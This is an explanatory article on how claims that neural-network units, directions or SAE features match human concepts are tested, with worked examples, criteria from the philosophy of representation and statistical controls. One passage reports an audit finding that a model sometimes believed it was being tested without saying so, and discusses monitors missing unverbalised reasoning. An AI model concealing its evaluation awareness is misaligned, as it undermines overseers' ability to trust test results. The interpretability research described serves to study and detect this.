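# Do the concepts inside neural networks match human concepts? How a claimed match is tested

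## Network units, human concepts and the claim that they match

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of a place, through a long series of simple calculations. A training procedure adjusts the numbers used in these calculations, often many millions of them, until the outputs are mostly right. Nobody has to decide what each part of the network should do, so researchers in the field of interpretability try to work it out afterwards. They usually describe their findings in terms of human concepts, reporting that one part of a network stands for curves, another for dog heads, and another for the truth of a sentence.

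In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) examined a network that had learned to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Five of these relate to aviation (airfield, airport terminal, hangar, landing deck and runway), but "airplane" is not one of the labels, and photographs of these places do not always contain one. Using Network Dissection, which compares where a unit is active with where objects are in the picture, they found that unit 150 picks out airplanes. They then tested the unit on ImageNet, a separate collection of photographs with labels for objects. A single cut-off on its activity distinguished airliners and warplanes from everything else with 85.6% balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates on airplanes and on everything else, so guessing scores 50%. In the scene photographs, the unit's most active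 regions matched the outlines of the airplanes less well, scoring 9.0% on a measure where a perfect fit is 100%.

Whether the network contains the concept of an airplane depends on what a unit is, what a concept is, and what it takes for a unit to stand for a concept.

### Layers, activations and directions

A network computes in layers, each of which takes the numbers from the layer before and produces new ones. A neuron computes one of these numbers. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed function, commonly one that replaces negative sums with zero. Training adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error on the training examples. After training, the weights are fixed, but the numbers that the neurons produce, called activations, vary from one input to the next. The list of all the activations in a layer is that layer's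 activation vector. A language model works the same way, except that it computes a separate vector for each word or piece of a word.

Each unit in a convolutional layer of an image network, such as unit 150, is a small filter that slides over the whole picture and produces a grid of activations, one for each position. To get one number per photograph, Bau and colleagues took the highest value in the grid. Their cut-off for "airplane" was 23.4.

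"Unit" is a convenient word for anything in a network that yields a single number for each input. Neurons qualify, and so do filters once someone has boiled the grid down to a number. A direction in activation space also qualifies, and here a small invented example helps. Suppose a layer has only three neurons. A photograph of a hangar with an airplane in it produces the activations (2, 3, 1), and a photograph of an empty hangar produces (3, 0, 4). A direction is another list of three numbers, say (0.6, 0.8, 0). To read it, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products, an operation known as the dot product:

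Airplane in hangar: 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 3 + 0 × 1 = 3.6

Empty hangar: 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 0 + 0 × 4 = 1.8

The picture with the airplane scores twice as high. The first neuron alone would have ranked the two pictures the wrong way round, with 2 for the airplane picture and 3 for the other. A single neuron is also a direction, since (1, 0, 0) reads off the first activation, so a claim about directions covers neurons too. The idea that concepts in general correspond to directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

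Someone who has a stack of airplane pictures can look for a direction that separates them from other pictures. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds directions without being told what to look for. It is a second, smaller network that takes activation vectors from the first and learns to rewrite each of them as a sum of a few entries from a long list of directions, usually several times longer than the activation vector itself. In the standard version, training makes this quantity as small as possible:

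‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here h is the activation vector, D is the list of directions and z is the amount of each direction in the sum. The first term measures how far the rebuilt vector is from the original. The second adds up the sizes of the amounts, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the strength of that push. In the three-neuron layer, the list might have 24 entries. The airplane picture's vector, (2, 3, 1), could be rebuilt as 3.6 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 1 × (0, 0, 1) = (2.16, 2.88, 1), which is close but not exact, with the other 22 amounts at zero. Real SAEs also leave some error. Each entry in the list is an SAE feature, and its amount for a given input is its activation. The features have no names at first, so a person or another model labels each one from the inputs on which it is most active.

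Researchers turned to directions and SAEs because many neurons can't be described by a single label. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe one in an image classifier that is active for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features in a layer than the layer has neurons. It does this by giving the features directions that are nearly at right angles to one another, which works as long as few features are active at once. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrates the effect in small artificial networks. For large language models, Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis, partly because polysemantic neurons can also form in networks that have more than enough neurons for their features.

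### What a concept is

Philosophers disagree about what concepts are. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), the philosopher of science Timo Freiesleben avoids the problem by asking what concepts do. They help people sort things. Someone who has the concept of a metro can tell, more or less competently, that the systems in Munich and London are both metros. Concepts also make tasks possible. A child has the concept of addition if she can solve moderately hard sums she has never seen before, and she can have it to a degree, for instance if she can add positive numbers but not negative ones. In *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, Räz (2023) adds that concepts allow inference. For example, if something is a cat, then it is an animal and probably has fur and four legs.

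Freiesleben counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. By that standard, "smartphone" is a human concept today but was not one a hundred years ago. Barez and colleagues define concepts even more broadly, as distinct pieces of information that recur across contexts, whether or not people have a word for them. Under these two definitions, a network could contain many concepts but few human ones.

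Philosophers since Gottlob Frege have distinguished a concept's extension, the things it applies to, from its intension, the meaning by virtue of which it applies to them. The extension of "cat" is all cats, and its intension is roughly what a person knows about what a cat is, namely an animal with a head, fur and usually four legs. The distinction matters for neural networks because people who label photographs of cats draw on the intension, but the network receives only the photographs and labels, which represent a small part of the extension. According to Räz, a network can still pick up some of the meaning if it comes to represent relations such as the one between cats and fur.

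The 85.6% for unit 150 is a result about extension. The unit's activity goes up for most things that people call airplanes and stays low for most things they do not. A score of this kind does not measure whether anything in the network connects airplanes with wings or runways.

### Carrier and content

Much confusion in this field comes from the word "feature", which sometimes means a part of the network, such as a neuron or a direction, and sometimes a property of the input, such as a curve, positive sentiment or the Golden Gate Bridge. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends distinguishing, as philosophers of mind already do, between the vehicle of a representation (its carrier) and its content. The carrier is the internal item that takes part in the computation, and the content is what that item represents. The two have quite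 different properties, just as the word "cat" has different properties from the animal.

Whether a language model represents facts about the world, or only statistical patterns among words, is a question about content. It can be asked separately from the question of whether the carriers are single neurons or directions across many neurons. Carriers and contents also need not correspond one to one. Bau and colleagues found more than one unit that matched "airplane", so a single content may have several carriers, while the neuron for cats and cars is a single carrier with several contents. Calling the carrier a unit and the content a concept avoids most of the confusion between them.

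### The common story and its three assumptions

Why would anyone expect a network to contain human concepts in the first place? Freiesleben reconstructs the reasoning that he finds, mostly unstated, across much of machine learning:

1. Neural networks now perform tasks that only humans could perform before, such as classifying videos or writing human-like text.
2. When humans perform these tasks they rely on concepts. They see images as made up of objects and texts as following grammatical rules.
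3. To do the same tasks, networks must have developed the same concepts.
4. The networks hold these concepts in particular parts, such as units, filters or layers.

Räz describes a familiar account from image recognition, in which the first layers of a network that classifies animals detect colors and textures, the middle layers combine these into eyes, ears and fur, and the last layer combines those into cats, dogs and cows.

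Freiesleben separates three assumptions in this story: that networks work well, that they learn human concepts, and that they represent those concepts in single units. None of the three guarantees the next. In his example, a network that tells sweaters from shoes could rely on the object's shape, which is close to what defines the class, or on pleats and shoelaces, which people also use as clues. It could also rely on a fine texture typical of sweaters that people never attend to, or on a background color that happens to go with shoes in this collection of photographs. Any of these might produce good scores on similar pictures, so good scores do not establish that the network uses human concepts. Even if it does, it may spread each concept over hundreds of neurons, in which case it would be wrong to label any single neuron with that concept. In the terms of the previous section, the second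 assumption is about content and the third is about carriers.

Olah and colleagues, the best-known proponents of the optimistic view, propose that features are the fundamental units of neural networks, that weights connect them into "circuits" which carry out understandable algorithms, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. They call these claims speculative but defend stating them in a strong form, even if some turn out to be false. Their confidence comes from studying individual neurons for what they describe as thousands of hours. They found that the typical neuron, or in some cases another direction in activation space, was understandable, including many that had looked mysterious at first.

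Freiesleben accepts that networks work well and finds evidence both for and against their learning human concepts, but he considers the evidence that single units store those concepts very weak. He asks that a unit be active when the concept is present and also play the concept's role in the prediction, and he thinks most of the celebrated examples fail one or both of these tests. Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, give a more general reason for doubt. They point out that people share concepts partly because they have to talk to one another about the world, and that training doesn't require this of a network. Some common training techniques also penalize reliance on individual neurons, which encourages the network to spread information across many of them.

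Freiesleben names Olah and colleagues as perhaps the strongest proponents of concepts in single units, and his evidence concerns neurons and filters. Olah and colleagues' own claim is about directions, with the single neuron as a frequent and convenient case. Showing that neurons rarely match human concepts would therefore count heavily against the claim Freiesleben attacks, but much less against the one Olah and colleagues make.

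### Why the labels matter

People already act on such labels. Some methods for explaining a network's decisions to its users assume that units stand for human concepts, and Freiesleben warns that if this assumption is faulty, the explanations will be too. The match also matters increasingly for safety work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, written for the AI company Anthropic, Lindsey (2026) reports a concern that capable models do more and more of their reasoning without putting it into words, so monitors that read only a model's text may catch less. This makes it more urgent to inspect activations directly. Lindsey adds that investigations of misbehavior often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

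Activations are lists of numbers, though, and a person or a program must first put them into words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained language models to do this and used the descriptions in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The descriptions suggested that the model sometimes believed it was being tested and did not say so, a finding the auditors checked with other methods. Such checks are needed because a description can be wrong. Suppose a monitor relies on a unit labelled "deception" that in fact responds to stories about liars. The monitor would raise an alarm over a harmless novel and might miss a model deceiving its user.

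## What would count as a match

A researcher who claims that unit 150 stands for airplanes needs a standard that the unit could fail to meet. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several, and they disagree about how strict the standard should be.

### Coactivation and functional role

Freiesleben sets two conditions for a unit to represent a concept. The first, coactivation, is that the unit is active when the input contains an instance of the concept. The second, functional role, is that removing or altering the unit removes or changes the concept's effect on the prediction. For example, a unit would represent addition if it were active whenever the network added two numbers and the network could no longer solve ordinary sums without it. Freiesleben says that a network whose units passed both tests would convince him.

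Taken literally, coactivation is too easy to satisfy, because a unit that is always active is also active whenever there is an airplane. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) splits the condition into sensitivity and specificity, using the example of an SAE feature labeled "Golden Gate Bridge" in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature is sensitive because it is strongly active when the bridge comes up, whether in English, in another language or in a picture. It is specific because it reaches its highest activations only then, though similar bridges may activate it weakly. Without the check for specificity, it might be a feature for bridges or famous landmarks in general.

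Unit 150's balanced accuracy of 85.6% averages its accuracy on images that contain the concept and images that don't. A score near 50% would have refuted coactivation. Testing functional role requires switching the unit off and checking whether the network gets worse at recognizing airfields and hangars but not kitchens and beaches. The unit would fail this test if nothing changed or if recognition of all scenes suffered equally.

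When removing a unit changes little, the result can be hard to interpret. Freiesleben notes that in ResNet, another image network, researchers could link up to 37 units to "airplane". Removing one might make little difference because 36 remain. He expects that removing all 37 would also do little damage, and he counts this as evidence against a match. But he is extrapolating from an experiment in which removing units lowered accuracy on a class by about 8% on average and by 50% in one extreme case. Removing all the airplane units together would be a better test.

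### Information, use and error

Suppose the language model BERT wrongly classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. Someone might explain this by saying that BERT treated "waltzes" as a verb. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) asks what would have to be true of BERT's activations for that explanation to be right. She gives three criteria: the activations must carry information about the property (here, whether a word is a noun or a verb), the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible, at least in principle, for the activations to misrepresent the property. She regards these as building blocks for a theory of representation, not a strict definition.

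Information is the easiest to establish. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that learns to read a property from a network's activations. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, defines the quantity involved as mutual information:

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

H(X) is the uncertainty about X, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. Let X be whether a photograph shows an airplane and Y be whether unit 150 is above its cut-off. If half of the photographs show airplanes and the unit is right 85.6% of the time in each half, the uncertainty drops from 1 bit to 0.59 bits, so the unit carries about 0.41 bits of information about X. Yetman's version of the criterion requires only that this amount be above zero, which makes it very weak, since almost everything correlates with something. In Yetman's example, a map of Toronto carries information about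 the streets and also about the ink available at the factory that printed it.

A network may also make no use of some information in its activations. Othello-GPT is a language model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, and probes can read the state of each square from its activations with an error rate of 1.7%. But Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that a sophisticated probe might recover just the list of moves from the activations, then work out the board using rules the probe itself had learned.

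Harding therefore tests use with an intervention she calls "ablate", which removes the information about the property and leaves the activations otherwise unchanged. If the system then does worse at its task, it was using the information. Leaving everything else unchanged is difficult. According to Williams and colleagues, Harding argues that one existing removal method, iterative null space projection, cannot distinguish the supposed concept from others confounded with it. For unit 150, the experiment is much the same as the test of functional role, and the same results would satisfy or refute the claim.

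However, Harding's verdict applies to one task at a time. Unit 150 might represent airplanes only for sorting scenes. Yetman thinks this is too narrow, because a representation should help explain behavior across many tasks, as a map of Toronto helps explain how its owner gets between any two points in the city. On Yetman's account, the internal state that carries the information must play a causal role in airplane-related behavior in general, and that behavior must hold up when conditions change a little. Testing this would require repeating the intervention on several tasks, with different photographs.

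These authors disagree about one criterion, misrepresentation. The case for it can start from an example in *Use and usability* (2026), which compares concepts of representation across several sciences. A person in prism glasses reaches to the left for an object on the right. It is natural to say that the person's visual system misrepresented where the object was, but if representing something means only carrying information about it, there is no basis for calling anything a misrepresentation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects this gap with the philosopher Jerry Fodor's "disjunction problem". Suppose unit 150 is also active for silver buses. Counting activations cannot settle whether it represents airplanes and is wrong about the buses, or represents "airplane or silver bus" and is never wrong.

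How the network uses an activation can help show whether a unit misrepresents. Suppose the network mistakes a picture of a bus station for an airfield, and unit 150 is highly active on the picture. Harding's "correct" intervention would set the unit's activation to a value appropriate for a picture without airplanes. If the network then recognized the bus station, we would have good reason to say it had mistaken the bus for an airplane. If such corrections never fixed an error, the claim that the unit misrepresents would lose its support. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) also includes a misrepresentation condition. In its example, a network treats two different shapes as the same, and this misrepresentation helps explain why it gives the wrong label.

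Yetman drops the misrepresentation condition. Harding wants correct representation to explain success and misrepresentation to explain failure, but in Yetman's view neither explains anything without an account of how the system uses the representation. A driver who reads an accurate map of Toronto with north and south reversed will keep getting lost, while one whose map is wrong about everything except the highways will do fine on the highways. Herrmann and Levinstein, in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), also leave out misrepresentation because they consider it redundant for their purposes.

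The two maps show that being wrong and failing are different things, but the silver bus is still a practical problem. Anyone who checks a label has to decide whether an unexpected activation is the network's mistake or a sign that the label is too narrow. So misrepresentation is worth testing for, even if it doesn't belong in the definition.

### Meaning, or a stand-in for it

A unit with no connection to wings or flight could pass all the tests so far. Räz argues that to possess a concept's meaning, and not just its extension, a network must also represent some of the inferences the concept allows, such as from "cat" to "fur". This doesn't require consciousness or mental states. Räz cites concepts that serve several classes as evidence that networks learn non-trivial relations between concepts. A network that classifies animals may use "fur" for both cats and dogs, and the scene network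 apparently learned "airplane" because the concept helps it recognize both airfields and hangars.

The link between airplanes and hangars is modest evidence, since it concerns where airplanes are more than what they are. The evidence would be stronger if units for wings and engines fed into unit 150, or if unit 150's activation fell when someone edited the wings out of a photograph without changing the background. If the unit depended on tarmac and not on wings, it would fail. There is no agreed number of relations that a network must get right, and people also vary in how many they know. A small child may know that airplanes fly but nothing about engines. Räz also warns that a network may detect "a shiny tube with horizontal bars" where people see a plane. This is a case of the underdetermination of meaning, in which several concepts fit the same examples.

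In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, Boge (2024) thinks that networks have functional concept proxies, which are something less than concepts. A proxy is anything that plays all the causal roles of a concept in a certain set of tasks but fails to do so in some task outside the set. The definition is deliberately broad. Boge accepts that an automatic door with an electric eye presumably has a proxy for "person", though only because its designers built it in, whereas neural networks can develop proxies by themselves.

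For Boge, real concepts are stable enough to reuse, open to revision, and connected to other meaningful concepts. Boge bases this standard partly on research on a parrot named Alex, who answered questions about whether objects had the same color or shape, even when the test used new objects and colors. According to one account Boge draws on, an animal can have the concept of a color only if it also has concepts of a contrasting color and of two contrasting properties of another kind, such as two shapes, and can combine these with the colors.

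Researchers can expose a proxy by changing the task slightly and looking for links that are missing or make no sense. Boge's main example is a network that generates pictures. As researchers switched off more of the units they had identified with trees, fewer trees appeared, so those units did play a causal role. But some units in such networks produced greyish-violet smudges, and no person would learn to connect beds with smudges when thinking about bedrooms. Boge argues that if smudges are as meaningful to the network as beds, it is doubtful that anything is meaningful to it, and it has more likely learned correlations between patterns of pixels.

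This seems too quick. A network may contain some units that produce rubbish and others that track something real, and the smudges alone do not show which kind the tree units are. Boge offers the view as a caution, and expects the case for real concepts to strengthen as networks take in several kinds of input. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, which responds to both text and images, is evidence of roughly that kind. Beckmann and Queloz regard such features as functionally analogous to human concepts because they bring together very different appearances of a thing, but the two do not think this makes a model's understanding human.

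If unit 150 passed Freiesleben's two tests, Boge would still count it only as a candidate proxy. To be more than that, it would have to keep functioning as the concept when the task changed, for instance to one involving a toy airplane on a bedroom floor or the question of whether the thing in the hangar could fly. A network that only sorts scenes can't answer questions about flying, so on this view its airplane unit is almost certainly a proxy. Showing that a unit is more than a proxy is much harder, because however many tasks it has passed, it may fail the next one. A tester who wants a usable answer therefore has to name the tasks beforehand.

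### Three uses of the word "faithful"

Interpretability papers use "faithful" in three senses. A label is faithful to a unit's activations if it correctly predicts which inputs activate the unit. An explanation is faithful to the computation if it identifies what actually led the network to its output. A unit is faithful to the human meaning of a word if it picks out what the word refers to, such as airplanes, and not look-alikes.

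Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process, from its plausibility, how convincing it is to people. A program trained on human-written explanations may produce very convincing ones, with no guarantee that they have anything to do with the model's decision. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and believes the explanation.

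An explanation can help people and still be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the model more when the highlighting looked sensible, and would make better decisions, even though the highlighting had no connection to the model's reasoning. They conclude that a test of faithfulness should not include human judgments of an explanation's quality. In *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024), separate scores for plausibility and faithfulness correlated positively on two datasets, but the sample was small, and a correlation would not show that a particular explanation is faithful.

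An explanation can have one of the three kinds of truth without the other two. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) examined an SAE feature in the language model Llama 3.1 that another model had labelled "references to coffee". The feature was active on the letters "coff" in general, including those in "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it and gave Llama the beginning of a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, Llama avoided "coffin" and used words like "casket". So an explanation that credited this feature with a role in producing "coffin" would be true to the computation, even though the label is false and the feature does not have the human meaning of "coffee".

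If every airplane in a collection of photographs is a shiny tube, and nothing else is, a unit that responds to shiny tubes will be active on exactly the airplane pictures. The label "airplane" then predicts the unit's activations perfectly, but the unit does not have the human meaning, because it would not respond to a wooden biplane. If the unit also has no effect on the rest of the network, any explanation of the network's behavior that cites it is false.

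A unit could also respond to every sort of airplane, including biplanes, and have the right connections to wings and flight, even though an annotator labelled it "runway" and a program cited it to explain why the network recognized a kitchen. The unit matches the human concept of an airplane, but the label and the explanation are both wrong. Calling the fit between label and activations "label accuracy" and keeping "faithfulness" for explanations helps avoid confusion.

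### Degrees and thresholds

Few units will pass or fail any of these tests outright. Freiesleben calls perfect representation the exception, and Herrmann and Levinstein say that models satisfy their criteria for belief to a greater or lesser degree. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation is an approximation that leaves things out, so it will be wrong on some inputs. A critic can therefore reject any method with a single counterexample, but this doesn't help someone decide whether a method is good enough to use. Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and propose measuring how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given range of inputs.

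Deciding whether a unit matches a concept requires a threshold for how much the unit's active regions must overlap with the concept's regions. The work on ResNet used 4%, which Freiesleben finds surprisingly low and unexplained. Unit 150, with an overlap of 9.0%, matches at that threshold but would not at 10%. A researcher who sees the score before choosing the threshold is in effect deciding whether the unit matches. This is a greater risk when comparing hundreds of units with hundreds of concepts, since some pairs will score well by chance.

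A sensible threshold depends on what the label is for. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 photographs show an airplane, and that unit 150 correctly classifies 85.6% of these and 85.6% of the rest. It will flag about 86 airplane pictures and 1,426 others, so only about 6% of the flagged pictures will contain an airplane. That could still help someone search a large archive, since only 1% of all the pictures contain one, but the unit would be nearly worthless as an alarm because most of its alerts would be false.

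For each criterion, the table gives the test and a typical false pass, which is a way a unit can appear to pass the test without matching the concept.

| Criterion | Test | Typical false pass |
|---|---|---|
| Freiesleben: coactivation | Compare activations on inputs with and without the concept | The unit responds to something that usually accompanies airplanes, such as tarmac |
| Freiesleben: functional role | Remove or alter the unit and compare predictions that involve the concept with others | Removal damages the whole network, and the tester looks only at airplane scenes |
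| Harding: information | Train a probe on the activations | The probe works out the concept by itself |
| Harding: use | Remove the information, leave the rest unchanged and measure performance | The removal also takes out a related concept, such as "runway" |
| Harding: misrepresentation | Correct the activation where the network errs and see whether the output improves | The change is so large that it forces the right answer in an abnormal way |
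| Yetman: role in robust behavior | Repeat the intervention across tasks and conditions | All the tasks use the same kind of photograph |
| Räz: inferential relations | Look for links to related concepts, such as wings | The links reflect only what tends to appear together in pictures |
| Boge: more than a proxy | Change the task and look for missing or senseless links | Nobody tried the task on which the unit fails |

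## Finding a candidate unit and ruling out chance

Every test in the table starts with a unit that has already been chosen. An image network has thousands of units and a large language model has far more, so researchers need a way to search. They can look for a unit that fits a given human concept, or extract units that seem important and name them afterwards. Either way, they compare so many units with so many concepts that some will match by chance.

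### Starting from a human concept

Network Dissection, the method that turned up unit 150, needs photographs in which the concepts are outlined, so that every pixel carries labels for things like its color, its material and the object it belongs to. For one unit and one concept, it works like this:

1. Run the photographs through the network and record the unit's grid of activations for each one.
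2. Enlarge each grid to the size of its photograph, which gives every pixel an activation.
3. Pick a cut-off so high that only a small share of all pixels, say 1%, exceeds it. These pixels are the unit's active region.
4. Divide the area that the active region shares with the labelled region by the area that the two cover together.

The result is the intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = |A ∩ C| / |A ∪ C|

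A is the set of pixels where the unit is active, and C is the set of pixels labeled with the concept. Suppose airplanes cover 5,000 pixels in a small collection of images, the unit is active on 1,000 pixels, and 600 of those lie on airplanes. The two sets together cover 5,000 + 1,000 − 600 = 5,400 pixels, so the IoU is 600 / 5,400, or about 0.11.

The 2017 study that introduced the method counted an IoU above 0.04 as a match. Freiesleben criticizes both this threshold and the results. Even the study's best examples reached only about 0.3. In ResNet, which had the most matches, only a small fraction of the units matched any concept, and only about a quarter of the concepts had a matching unit. Concepts with a matching unit often had many, and "airplane" had as many as 37.

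Some of this is an effect of the cut-off. In the example above, a unit active only on airplanes would still score just 1,000 / 5,000, or 0.20, because its active region is too small to cover them. Chance overlap gives a much lower score. If a unit is active on a random 1% of pixels and the concept covers 5%, they share 0.05% of the pixels and together cover 5.95%, for an IoU of about 0.008. A score of 0.04 is therefore a poor fit but well above chance, and Freiesleben's complaint is strongest against anyone who takes it to mean that the unit and the concept coincide.

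The 2017 study included its own test for chance. The researchers rotated the layer's activation space, which replaces each unit with a mixture of many units without changing the information in the layer as a whole. The match with human concepts got worse, so even if one disputes the threshold, the original units fitted the concepts better than arbitrary directions through the same layer did.

Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which Kim and colleagues published in 2018, needs only one set of pictures with the concept and one without, which takes less work to prepare than outlining objects in thousands of photographs. The researcher runs both sets through the network, records the activations in one layer and fits a linear classifier, which draws a flat boundary between the sets in activation space. The concept vector is the direction at right angles to this boundary (its normal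 vector). In the three-neuron layer from the earlier example, the airplane picture produced (2, 3, 1) and the empty hangar (3, 0, 4). The boundary halfway between them has the normal vector (−1, 3, −3), so activity in the second neuron counts in favor of "airplane" and activity in the other two counts against it.

TCAV then measures how sensitive the network's output is to this direction. Take the activations h for some picture, add a small amount ε of the concept vector v, and see how the network's score for a class such as "airfield" changes:

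S = [score(h + εv) − score(h)] / ε

If S is positive for most pictures of airfields, moving toward "airplane" generally raises the network's confidence that the picture shows an airfield. Freiesleben counts such results as evidence that networks learn some human concepts. One image classifier relied on red to recognize fire engines, and another relied on gender to recognize aprons, which it associated with women. An auditor worried about gender can test for its influence directly, without knowing which neurons are involved.

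A linear classifier can also easily find a boundary that doesn't correspond to any concept. If you split 100 pictures at random into two groups, a flat boundary in a layer of 2,000 neurons will almost certainly separate them perfectly, because there are more dimensions than pictures. The classifier therefore has to be tested on pictures it was not fitted to. It is also worth repeating the whole procedure with random groups to measure how much sensitivity appears when there is no concept to find.

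Both methods search only for concepts that someone thought to put on the list. Freiesleben points out that TCAV cannot discover the non-human concepts a network relies on, because someone would have to supply examples of them.

### Starting from the network

Clustering is the simplest way to draw candidates from the network itself. Researchers cut photographs into patches, record a layer's activation vector for each patch, and group the vectors that lie close together. If the patches in one group all show wheels, then closeness to the group's center is a candidate unit for "wheel". They can also cluster the neurons themselves. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports tests of whether groups of neurons found this way are more important or more coherent than random groups from the same network.

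A patch usually contains more than one thing, and matrix factorization allows for that. The activation vectors form a table with one row per patch. With 10,000 patches and 500 neurons, the table holds 5 million numbers. Factorization finds a small set of directions, say 20, and an amount of each direction for every patch, that together reproduce the table as closely as possible. The directions and amounts take up only 210,000 numbers, so each direction has to capture something that recurs in many patches.

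SAEs belong to this route too. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used an SAE to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer language model, and others have since scaled the method to much larger models.

None of these methods needs labelled examples, and any of them can find a concept that has no name or that nobody would have thought to look for. But someone has to name the concept later, and wishful thinking can influence the name they choose. One popular aid for image networks is activation maximization, in which a program adjusts the pixels of a picture until the unit is as active as possible. Freiesleben shows three such pictures for one unit, made with slightly different settings, in which a viewer might see cat heads, car fronts and bee bodies. The pictures are murky, which tends to make people see familiar things in them. Freiesleben suspects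 that people also miss any texture they have no word for.

Someone with a definite question, such as whether a hiring model uses gender, should start from the concept, but finding out what a model contains requires starting from the model. A name given to a unit in this second way has to be tested on new examples, not the ones that suggested it.

### Twelve million comparisons

Comparing 10,000 units in a network with a list of 1,200 concepts means testing 12 million pairs. If none of the units is related to any of the concepts, a test that passes only one in 100,000 unrelated pairs will still produce about 120 matches by chance. A researcher could choose the ten that look most convincing for a paper and leave out the other 110.

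The bluntest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the error rate one is willing to accept by the number of comparisons. To keep the chance of even one false match below 5%, each pair would need a p-value (the probability of so good a match arising by luck) below about 0.000000004. That would discard many real matches too. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* uses the gentler Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false matches among those accepted. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest and find the last position k at which

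p_k ≤ kα / m

where α is the acceptable share. Everything up to that position counts as a match. With 12 million pairs and α = 0.05, the thousandth pair on the list needs a p-value of about 0.000004. Luck alone would produce around 50 pairs that good, which is 5% of the thousand.

The procedure assumes that the comparisons are independent, but here they are not, because units in a layer share their inputs and "airplane", "wing" and "runway" appear in the same photographs. The bigger problem is that computing the p-values requires knowing how well a meaningless unit would match a concept.

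### Dead salmon and untrained networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and in effect asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the task, because it made many comparisons without correcting for them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar experiment on the language model BERT, with random weights instead of trained ones. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and checked whether the main directions of variation in each layer correlated with positive or negative sentiment. Several directions correlated with sentiment at the usual 5% significance level.

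A correction for multiple comparisons removes those correlations. But a probe trained on the random network's activations also predicted sentiment with some success. Even a random network turns "dreadful" and "delightful" into different activations, and the probe can learn from its labels which is which. The information about sentiment was already in the sentence, and the network preserved enough of it for the probe to use. According to the paper, the hard cases are effects that are large compared with guessing but no larger than in a randomized network.

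A claim needs a null model, which is a system that lacks the thing in question but goes through exactly the same analysis. The salmon paper lists several null models besides a fully random network. Resetting the weights of one block of layers can show whether the effect depends on that block. Rotating the activations, as the 2017 study did, can show whether single neurons are special. A half-trained copy of the network can show when the effect appeared.

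If the null model is too weak, chance matches look significant. *PhysSAE* (2026) studies networks trained to solve equations from physics, where both the activations and the physical quantities vary smoothly over space and time. Shuffling a quantity's values at random across the grid would give too weak a null model, because it produces jagged noise, and any smooth quantity matches the activations better than that. *PhysSAE* instead compares each network with five untrained networks of the same design and with networks trained on other equations, at least 20 in all. Every network goes through the same steps, including training its own SAE, and a result has to beat the 95th percentile of the comparison networks' scores. Testing an airplane unit against randomly scattered pixels would also be too weak, because objects in photographs and the active regions of most units both form connected patches.

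To test unit 150 fairly, a researcher might make 19 untrained copies of the scene network, run Network Dissection on each, and record the highest IoU for "airplane" that any unit in each copy achieves. The researcher would then compare these 19 scores with the score of the best airplane unit in the trained network. If training made no difference, the trained network's score would be the highest of the 20 only one time in 20. Using the best unit from each copy accounts for the researcher's search through many units in the trained network. If the researcher chose "airplane" because it scored high, rather than beforehand, each copy's score should be its highest IoU for any concept on the list.

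### How SAEs fare against random baselines

SAEs have done badly in comparisons like these. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random weights. They had a language model label 100 sampled features from each SAE, then scored the labels by how well they predicted where the features were active. In many settings, the random models scored about as well as the trained ones. As a control, they replaced each word's usual vector in a trained model with fresh random noise, so that a word had a different vector each time it appeared. The scores then fell nearly to chance, which shows that the method does not give high scores to everything.

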